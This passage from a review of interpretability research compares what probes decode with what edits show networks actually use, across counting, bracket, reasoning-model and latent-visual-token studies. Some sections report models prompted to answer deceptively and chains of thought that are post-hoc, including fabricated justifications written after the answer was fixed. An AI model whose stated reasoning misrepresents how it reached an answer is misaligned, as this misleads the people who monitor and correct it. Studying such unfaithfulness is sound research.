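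These results show only that the networks do not pass the quotient from the token for D to the answer. The output positions might still compute the quotient separately, and Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine the three numbers.

### Counting shapes in a picture

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded and what the network uses. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images containing one to ten shapes. It got every test image right. The network computes its final answer from the CLS token, an extra vector alongside those for the image's patches.

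In one test, the first image showed a square and a rectangle, and the second showed only the square. Huang and Chang copied the square's vector from the first image to the same place in the second. In the middle layers, this changed the network's count for the second image from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed the count for the first image from 2 to 1, so the square's vector must have carried some information about the rest of the image. Linear probes could not accurately decode the count from the shapes' vectors in these layers. In the final layers, probes could decode it with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the vectors had no effect. Probes could decode the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token's vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

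The order of processing could explain most of this. The network's answer is read from the CLS token, so a count held at a shape's position has no effect unless a later attention layer moves it there. A patch to the CLS token in the middle layers can fail because later layers write to it again. Huang and Chang propose a similar explanation but call it preliminary.

It is less clear why a poorly decodable count has such a strong effect. The probe had to choose among ten counts using a single shape's vector, whereas the patch only had to change the answer by one, so a rough signal could be enough. Consistent with this, when the researchers copied a rectangle's vector from an image with four shapes into one with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 and never reached 4. The network may also encode the count in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

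### Matching brackets

In a sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The depth is the number of open brackets, which here runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket. They scored each network on whether it chose the right type of closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten places earlier.

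On the four harder versions of the task, linear probes recovered depth with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89. Removing the directions the probes found did not lower the network's score. The network relied instead on attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking this connection in the second layer lowered the score by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random connection.

The result was similar for distance, the number of steps between two brackets when the nesting is drawn as a tree. Removing the two dimensions that best encoded distance did not lower performance, while removing two random dimensions of the 64 lowered it by about 20 points on average. But distance was barely decodable. The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true values, and its R² was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

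The result for depth also has a simpler explanation. The score measures how well the network predicts the type of the next bracket, and knowing the depth does not help with that. Depth would help with predictions the score does not measure, such as that a sequence at its maximum depth must close a bracket next.

The effect of removing these directions may also depend on where they are removed. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last layer, after attention had already found the matching bracket. They also removed the same directions from the keys and queries of the second layer's attention, which compares each position's query with other positions' keys. Attention to the matching bracket, normally close to 1, then fell by 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that the network uses some of this information earlier, to find the bracket. This evidence is weaker than it looks,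 because the test removed at least eight dimensions and Sharma and colleagues do not report removing random dimensions for comparison. In the residual stream, removing eight random dimensions lowered the score by 49 points.

### Hierarchical reasoning models

A hierarchical reasoning model refines a whole grid over several rounds. It has two internal states, a low-level one that it updates often and a high-level one that it updates less often and uses to produce the answer. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-weight version on Sudoku, 30-by-30 mazes and ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which each puzzle has its own rule for transforming a grid.

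Linear probes on the final high-level state were about 88% accurate at detecting violations of Sudoku's row, column and box rules, and 95.7% accurate at predicting whether the model's path through a maze was valid. On ARC-AGI-2, they were 97.2% accurate at predicting whether a square changed colour. These figures are hard to judge because Rodrigues and Kang's main results do not include the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

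On Sudoku and mazes, removing the probes' directions had little effect, no more than removing random directions. But setting the whole high-level state to zero in every round lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points. Rodrigues and Kang did not edit whole states on ARC-AGI-2 because its puzzles differ too much for the results to be interpreted.

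Probe accuracy also did not show which state carried the route through a maze. Probes predicted whether the path was valid almost as accurately from the low-level state (92.1%) as from the high-level one. But replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points in all but the earliest rounds. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round.

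Rodrigues and Kang then used a sparse autoencoder to look for better directions. This is a separate network trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large collection. On Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features lowered performance by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. They conclude that the model spreads its computation across the whole state. This is plausible, but the most active features may not be the most important. The failure of the probes' directions is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the state may contain other copies of the same information.

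### Counting identical items

Language models can hold a count that they fail to report. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items, such as a row of letter a's separated by commas. The median model stopped counting reliably at 50 items, and the best model at 627.

Dai and Fan trained linear readouts to predict the count from six open models' activations at the end of the prompt. For lengths that a model could usually count, the best of these readouts gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time after rounding. Yet changing the readable count at that position almost never changed the answer, even though some of the edits were large. In one model, an edit meant to change the count by 20 moved the activation more than half the distance between the activations for two real counts.

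Dai and Fan next shifted the internal count at the positions of all the items instead of at the end of the prompt. In the middle layers of three models, this edit now moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the count. It had no effect in early layers, probably because the model could still recount the items, or in late layers, where the answer had already formed.

In a third experiment on the same three models, Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length, then added more items. A model that continued counting from the replaced activations would answer with the other sequence's count plus the number of new items. The models gave exactly this answer in 26 of 51 cases. These models therefore use a running count, but they read it from the items rather than from the place where the first probes found it.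 The other three models did not respond to the shifted count at any of the four tested layers, although they may use it at a layer in between.

The six models were less accurate when the prompt mixed the items with distractors, giving the exact count 10% to 48% of the time. For three of them, a linear readout of the activations gave the exact count more often than the model did.

### A probe for truth

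A probe can find a direction that the network uses and still mislead us about which parts of that direction matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. Removing the probe's direction changed the answer for 18.1% of statements, so the model used at least some of the information in that direction.

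They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking was by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's, and the second was by how much a slight change in the feature shifted the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

| Features removed (16 in each case) | Answers changed (%) |
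|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, allowing for how active they are | 17.6 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| Largest effect from a slight change | 5.4 |
| Random | 0.8 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output does not explain these changes. The features most closely aligned with the probe did poorly because alignment ignores whether a feature is active. A feature can point in exactly the probe's direction but contribute nothing on the statements being tested. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the features they picked using the probe had almost as much effect as the probe's whole direction. The result is a reason not to read a probe's weights as a list of what the model uses, but it does not show that the probe found something unused. It also comes from one layer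 of one model.

### Why an edit can fail

There are at least four reasons why a probe might decode some information when editing it doesn't change the output as expected.

The information may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also happens at others, where the network may not use the result. Darade and Thorat suggest that this may be why the quotient appears at the token for D. Differences in wording can also make information decodable. In a test on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a probe distinguished tasks perfectly at every layer, largely because their prompts contained different words. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the probe therefore did not indicate where editing the model would have the largest effect,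 which was at layer 5.

The network may also have redundant copies of the information, which survive when researchers remove only the direction that a probe reads. *Refit the Probe* found that this is common. After its author removed a probe's direction, a new probe trained on the edited activations was as accurate as the first in every case he checked. He then kept training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained networks lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when he removed all of these directions at once, compared with less than 3% when he removed the same number of random directions. One of these networks had lost 0.02% of its accuracy on the parity task when he removed only the first direction.

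Rodrigues and Kang compared their probes' directions with random ones but did not repeat the removal in this way, so their hierarchical reasoning model may well use the information their probes decoded. This objection does not apply to the base-digit networks, because Darade and Thorat replaced everything the output positions read from the token for D, including any copies of the quotient.

A third possibility is that the network uses the information at another layer or position, as in the models that counted items. Researchers often edit the layer where a probe works best, but that can be the wrong layer. In every pretrained network that *Refit the Probe* examined, the probe was most accurate several layers after the one where removing the information did the most damage.

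Finally, the edit may have put the network into an unnatural state. Suppose a network stores the hours of a clock as points on a circle, with 12 at (1, 0) and 3 at (0, 1). Copying only the second coordinate from 3 to 12 gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle and does not stand for any hour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that for most arrangements of activations, swapping coordinates must eventually produce states that never occur naturally. We cannot predict how later layers will respond to such a state, and a change that would normally affect them may have no effect.

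Patching a network can also make unused information look important by putting the network in an unnatural state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the expected answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

Different tests can tell these four explanations apart.

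| Explanations | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| By-product or redundant copies | Keep removing directions until no new probe beats chance, and compare with removing as many random ones | If the output suffers much more than in the comparison, the network was using copies. If not, the information there is a by-product. |
| By-product or use elsewhere | Repeat the edit at other layers and positions | If the output changes as predicted at one of them, the network uses the information there. If it never does, the information is probably a by-product. |
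| Redundant copies or use elsewhere | Train a new probe on the edited activations | If it still finds the old value, a copy remains in the same place. If it does not and the output is unchanged, the network must be getting what it needs from somewhere else. |
| An unnatural state or any of the other three | Repeat the edit with values from real inputs, keeping the whole activation within its normal range | If the output now changes as predicted, the unnatural state was the problem. If not, one of the other explanations is more likely. |

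*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives an example of the last test. It measured how much activations normally vary between inputs and showed that its edits stayed within that range. The edits also moved the activations by similar amounts at every position but affected the output only at certain positions, which general disruption would not explain.

More than one explanation can be true at once. Sharma and colleagues also trained four small transformers to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking the verb's attention to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth got part of the information through the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

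The test for redundant copies is also incomplete, because it removes only the information that a linear probe can decode. A network could still be using a copy in some other form. With Huang and Chang's images, a linear probe decodes shape poorly, but information about shape can still change the answer.

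## Answers that can be decoded before the model writes them

The point at which an answer becomes decodable suggests where the model computed it. If a probe can decode the answer as soon as the model has read the question, the reasoning text that follows may add little. The model probably needed its written steps if the answer becomes decodable only after the last one. But a model can also take steps without writing anything, as information passes from one layer to the next.

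### Steps taken between layers

To say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, a model first has to identify the animal. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to study such steps that the model doesn't write out. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations, the model's answer changed, even though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "spider".

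With a longer calculation, the lens shows the order of the steps. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly gave 49 as the value of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. Gurnee and colleagues number a model's layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 began to rise in the lens's ranking about a third of the way through the model. But 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers, so the answer became clearly readable only just before the model wrote it. Patching experiments confirmed that these were the depths at which each number mattered to the result.

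Gurnee and colleagues repeated the spider experiment on 50 two-step questions, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps might have worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained a little of the direction for "eight". To check, they also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was using "spider" before it had computed "eight".

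In another experiment, the researchers measured each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Lens directions accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance in these averages. Yet swapping this part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original value, the answer changed as intended on only 6%.

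Swaps were less reliable when the same direction was used for many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the capital, the language and the continent, but swaps worked in only 76 of 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and numbers. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely shown, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers in a form that the lens cannot detect.

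A model can also settle on a later word and use it to choose the words before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

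Whether a model uses a decodable concept can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model was asked a question about the language or told to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish despite the swap.

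Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the model doesn't need to hold the steps internally if it writes them down.

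### Answers that precede the reasoning

For some questions, a model's answer can be decoded before the model writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained linear probes on the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict the model's final answer. They report the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows averages over the five models.

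| Task | AUC before reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Is a social action acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Is a sports statement plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Does a conclusion follow logically? | 0.748 | 9.7 |

The probes tracked the models' answers rather than the correct ones. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. Cox and colleagues argue that an answer is harder to decode in advance when the model has to reason to find it. This fits the averages but not the individual models. On the logic task, reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B the most, by 24 points, yet its answers were the easiest to predict.

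Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to a model's activations while it wrote its reasoning. This changed more answers than adding an unrelated direction of the same size, so the direction can influence the answer. Sometimes the model wrote a false claim to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they added the direction at every token the model generated, not at the colon where they had trained the probe, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model later uses the answer that can be decoded at the colon.

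An answer that can be decoded early can still change. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually gave the same answer without their written reasoning. But when Cox and colleagues replaced it with reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, where the early probes were almost perfect.

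### During a long chain of thought

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science problems.

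Linear probes on single activations did little better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and predict the answer from the weighted average of the activations. (Cox and colleagues could use single activations because their probes always read the same token of the prompt.) On MMLU-Redux, the attention probes were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before another language model could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually.

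In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident at the first step and remained so until the end. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and taking the probe's prediction as the answer, cut the reasoning text by 68% and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. But some of the reasoning changed the model's answer. In one response about Python, the probe predicted the answer for version 2 until the model identified the question as being about version 3. The prediction then changed along with the text.

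Some answers cannot be decoded until the model has written nearly all of its reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. After Qwen3-32B had counted all but the last digit, a probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.94. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model could in principle have counted ahead, but the probe found no sign that it had.

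On knowledge questions, Xu and colleagues could decode something about the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told not to reason. The researchers conclude that the predictions reflect a vague impression rather than a worked-out plan, but the probe may instead have missed some of the information in the model's representations.

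Researchers can also interrupt a model's reasoning to find out when it settles on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, the boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning, depending on the dataset, and 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's. Attention probes could often detect from the activations that a model had passed the boundary, even on kinds of problem the probes had not been trained on.

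Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths problems.

| Numbers changed | Answers preserved, changes before the boundary (%) | Answers preserved, changes after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

Scalena and colleagues deleted the later text when they changed the earlier numbers, so the model had no chance to correct the errors, which biases the comparison somewhat towards their conclusion. Models also don't entirely ignore what they write after the boundary, since changing half of the numbers there altered more than a quarter of the answers. The researchers caution that the later text may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal.

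Other probes predict whether an answer will be right, rather than what it will be. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models solving maths and logic problems. For one model with 8 billion weights, the probe's accuracy was 65% one tenth of the way through the passage leading to an answer, and 79% once the model had written the answer. Part of the early accuracy may just reflect how difficult the problem is, because a model is more likely to be right about an easy one.

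Editing experiments suggest that at least one model uses internal signals to check its work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on an arithmetic puzzle called CountDown. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from verifying its solutions.

### The final answer or the next name?

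Models often name several candidates before they choose one. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that seems to detect the model's choice may therefore be detecting only the name it is about to write.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated a model's final answer from the next candidate it names by looking at moments when the model was about to name a candidate it would not choose. They trained two probes of the same kind on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate named and the other the final answer. Their main test, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which a model follows rules to pick one of several candidates. The test used only positions where the model had not yet named the right answer, in responses that ended correctly.

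| Model and task | Next candidate named (%) | Chance (%) | Final answer (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5 | 21.1 | 16.6 | 17.3 |

Too few logical deduction responses met the condition about the right answer, so the last row includes some positions after the model had named that answer. The chance levels differ because the next candidate is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer option.

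The final answer became decodable in Qwen3.5-4B when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 18.2%, about chance. It rose to 85.7% one token before the answer and fell to 38.9% two tokens after. Someone who tested only the position just before the answer would have concluded that the model clearly represented its decision.

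A probe can also miss an answer that the activations contain. Han and colleagues checked for this by adding a vector for the right answer to the DecisionDepth activations. Adding the vector at a tenth of full strength raised the final-answer probe's accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect some answers in that form, but the model could have stored its answer in another form.

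Han and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using attention probes like those in *Reasoning Theater*. The final-answer probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the next-letter probe. This comparison favours the final-answer probe because the final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter keeps changing. But even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40.2 points above its baseline. On questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%.

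The model being about to mention the answer therefore probably does not explain every case of early decoding. It probably does not explain Cox and colleagues' results either, because their probes read the prompt, before the model had begun to discuss the question. Han and colleagues could not tell why their two results differed, because they had changed the model, the task, the positions and the probe all at once. They tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes did not train properly.

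In Qwen3.5-4B, they also replaced the layer 20 activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same response. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no edit.

Han and colleagues draw no causal conclusion about whether this internal state controls the next name or the final decision. The full activation just before a word has to carry what later layers need to write that word, so copying it would be expected to change the next name. The stability of the final answer is harder to interpret. They ran this experiment as an exploration after an earlier one had failed, and had not set a limit in advance for how small an effect would count as none. In the failed experiment,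 they tried to push the model towards a different answer at the point where it writes the answer, and changed none of 400, so they had no edit that they knew could change the model's decision. A swap at a single token also leaves the puzzle and the earlier reasoning intact, and a model that solves 98.7% of these puzzles may work out the right answer again.

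## Training models to form readable representations

Most of the networks described so far learned to predict moves, routes or words, and any readable representations they formed were by-products. Researchers have studied when ordinary training produces such representations. They have also tried to train models to form particular ones, which goes further than prompting a model to visualise something.

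### When training recovers hidden variables

A network's training data often depend on variables it never sees directly, as legal moves in Othello depend on who owns each disc. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) worked out mathematically when a network should recover such hidden variables. Recovering them is difficult because many representations fit the data equally well. Suppose two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, are each either 1 or −1, and the network's inputs are x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁z₂. The inputs determine both variables, because x₁ is z₁ and multiplying x₁ by x₂ gives z₂. The network could solve a task directly from the inputs, or it could work out z₁ and z₂ first.

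Zhang and colleagues assume that training favours simple solutions. They measure a formula's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term.

| Value to compute | Degree using x₁ and x₂ | Degree using z₁ and z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| z₂ | 2 | 1 |
| z₁z₂ | 1 | 2 |

A network that uses the hidden variables also has to compute them, which adds 1 for z₁ and 2 for z₂. If its only task is to find z₂, the total is 3 + 1 = 4, compared with 2 for going directly from the inputs. But the network computes the hidden variables only once for all its tasks. Suppose it has to find z₂, z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. Each has degree 2 in the inputs, for a total of 8. Each has degree 1 in the hidden variables, so the total is 3 + 4 = 7, including the 3 for computing those variables. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, going directly from input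 to answer is never more complex for a single task, but a shared representation is simpler overall if it simplifies enough tasks. The magic square is likewise worth the effort over many games.

If every possible task is equally likely, no representation is simpler on average, even across many tasks, because each one makes some tasks easier and others harder, as the table shows for z₂ and z₁z₂. The hidden variables have an advantage only if tasks that are simple functions of them come up more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that with even a slight bias toward such tasks, the simplest solution recovers every hidden variable, though perhaps in a different order or with the sign reversed, so a linear readout can find them all.

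This is a reason to expect language models to form readable representations, since predicting the next word in all kinds of text amounts to performing many tasks. But the proof assumes an unlimited number of tasks and a training process that finds the simplest solution. It also assumes that the correct answer to some tasks is a hidden variable itself, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition is often unnecessary.

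The result also depends on which functions a network can compute easily. Networks that replace negative sums with 0 can fit a curve such as x² over the range they trained on but are inaccurate outside it. Zhang and colleagues changed half of the units in each layer to output either their input or its square, and the networks then did much better outside the range. A similar change reduced a transformer's errors in predicting the motion of objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes. In theory, recovering the hidden variables can also help a network with unfamiliar data. This fits the finding that walls became readable in a maze network's representations as it improved on new mazes.

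### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can produce the right output even if its internal parts are badly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Every hidden unit also has a value at each position, so the researchers could display each unit's values as a picture too.

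One of the skull networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people chose pictures they liked and a program made new variations of the networks that drew them. The process had no fixed target and could add units and connections. Kumar and colleagues trained another network in the usual way to reproduce the finished skull.

The two networks drew the same skull, but their hidden units looked very different. The trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several unconnected parts each handle a piece of the same regularity. For example, a fractured network might draw the two sides of a symmetrical picture separately, instead of using one unit that responds equally to points on the left and right and that later units can reuse. "Entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other, so that changing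 a person's hair colour in a generated image might also change the trees in the background. The Picbreeder networks had few of these problems, and varying their weights produced much more meaningful variations of the picture.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may be fractured too, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. They think fracture is most likely when training aims at one fixed target, and they don't blame the usual training method in itself. Zhang and colleagues' result supports this view, because a reusable representation doesn't make a single task any simpler. Language models learn from far more varied data, so they may be less fractured. If they are fractured, a probe could find a concept in one kind of text and miss a separate copy that the model uses in another.

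### How latent visual tokens work

Researchers can also show a model what representation to form, and have done so mainly with models that answer questions about images. Suppose the question is what colour a tiny sign is in a photograph of a street. A person might zoom in on the sign, so the researchers prepare a helper image, in this case an enlarged crop of the sign, and train the model to generate latent visual tokens that represent this image.

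1. The part of the model that turns images into vectors encodes the helper image. The researchers reduce the result to a small number of target vectors, often around ten.
2. They add the target vectors to a training example, between the question and the answer. One special token marks where the vectors start and another marks where they end.
3. Between these markers, the model outputs vectors instead of choosing words. Training moves the vectors closer to the targets and also makes the correct text more likely.
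4. A second stage usually drops the targets and trains the model only on its text or on whether its answers are right.
5. At test time, the model has no helper image. It writes the start marker, generates the vectors one at a time, using each as its next input, and then goes back to writing words.

In the third step, training minimises

text error + γ × average distance between generated and target vectors

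where γ sets how much the vectors count relative to the text.

*Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) introduced Mirage, the first of these systems, and reported that Mirage consistently beat text-only versions on four tests of spatial reasoning. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes four later systems, which differ mainly in their training targets. LVR encodes the whole image and uses the vectors for the relevant region, while LanteRn crops that region and encodes it separately. ILVR generates several blocks of vectors and gets its targets from a slowly updated copy of the model. Monet gets its targets from the activations of a version of the model that is given the helper images.

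The gains are fairly small. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images, on four sets of questions that mostly depend on fine details. They retrained ILVR themselves and built their own system, MVH.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.8 |
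| Ordinary fine-tuning, then training on answers | 66.9 |
| ILVR | 67.0 |
| Monet | 67.6 |
| MVH | 69.7 |

ILVR and Monet improved on the original model by 3.5 and 4.1 points, but ordinary fine-tuning without latent tokens accounts for most of this. LVR's measured gain varies between papers. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *UniVLR*, found LVR 3.2 points better than the original model on V*, a set of 191 questions about details in high-resolution images, but 7.1 points worse on another set, MME-RealWorld-Lite. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, found it 0.5 points better on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

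### Answering from the vectors alone

If latent tokens work like a mental picture, a model should be able to answer from them without seeing the image. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 new multiple-choice questions about images from V*. Monet got 77% right with the image. When it was given only the latent tokens it had generated for an earlier question about the same part of the image, it did worse than models that guessed from the question's text. But the new questions asked about different properties of the same objects, and tokens that record a sign's colour may be no help with its shape.

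Guo and colleagues kept the original questions, which makes their test fairer. They recorded the vectors that a model generated with the image present, then blanked out the image and reinserted the vectors. An early version of MVH was 84.5% accurate with the image and 22.8% accurate without it. Reinserting the vectors raised accuracy only to 27.6%, recovering 7.8% of what was lost. This figure is rough because few examples were suitable for the test.

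They also inserted vectors from one question while the model was answering another. The model gave the first question's answer in only 5% to 13% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The rate can be below chance because the model still receives the current question's image and mostly answers that question.

### Replacing the vectors

Viveiros and colleagues replaced the vectors in four systems but kept the original image. They used questions from VisCoT, a dataset that includes the correct helper images, so they could also give each model ideal vectors.

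| Vectors the model receives | LVR (%) | LanteRn (%) | ILVR (%) | Monet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 73 | 83 | 62 | 83 |
| From an unrelated image | 73 | 82 | 64 | 81 |
| None | 78 | 82 | 60 | 83 |
| From the correct helper image | 77 | 83 | 63 | 86 |

The models did about as well with vectors from an unrelated image as with their own, and LVR did best with no vectors. Li and colleagues found much the same for Monet when they replaced all its latent tokens with a single fixed vector on every question. Monet's accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other sets.

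These tests have the same weakness as removing one of several copies of some information. The helper images are mostly crops of the original image, so a model can get the same details from the original without using its latent tokens. Training therefore does little to make the model use them. Viveiros and colleagues checked this by training a version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of vectors. It was 79% accurate, the same as a version that received ideal vectors.

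They then trained LanteRn on images with the relevant region covered, so only the vectors showed what was there. This version was 75% accurate with ideal vectors, 61% with vectors from an unrelated region and 59% with noise. So a model can learn to use latent tokens if it can't get the information another way.

The most informative test used shapes like those in Tetris. The model sees one shape before and after a rotation, and must choose which of four pictures shows another shape rotated by the same amount. The helper image shows the rotation, which the model would otherwise have to work out.

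| Vectors the model receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 86 |
| Its own | 33 |
| From another example's helper image | 30 |
| Zeros | 25 |
| None (trained with placeholders) | 34 |

Random guessing would score 25%. LanteRn could usually read the answer from ideal vectors, but it could not generate those vectors itself.

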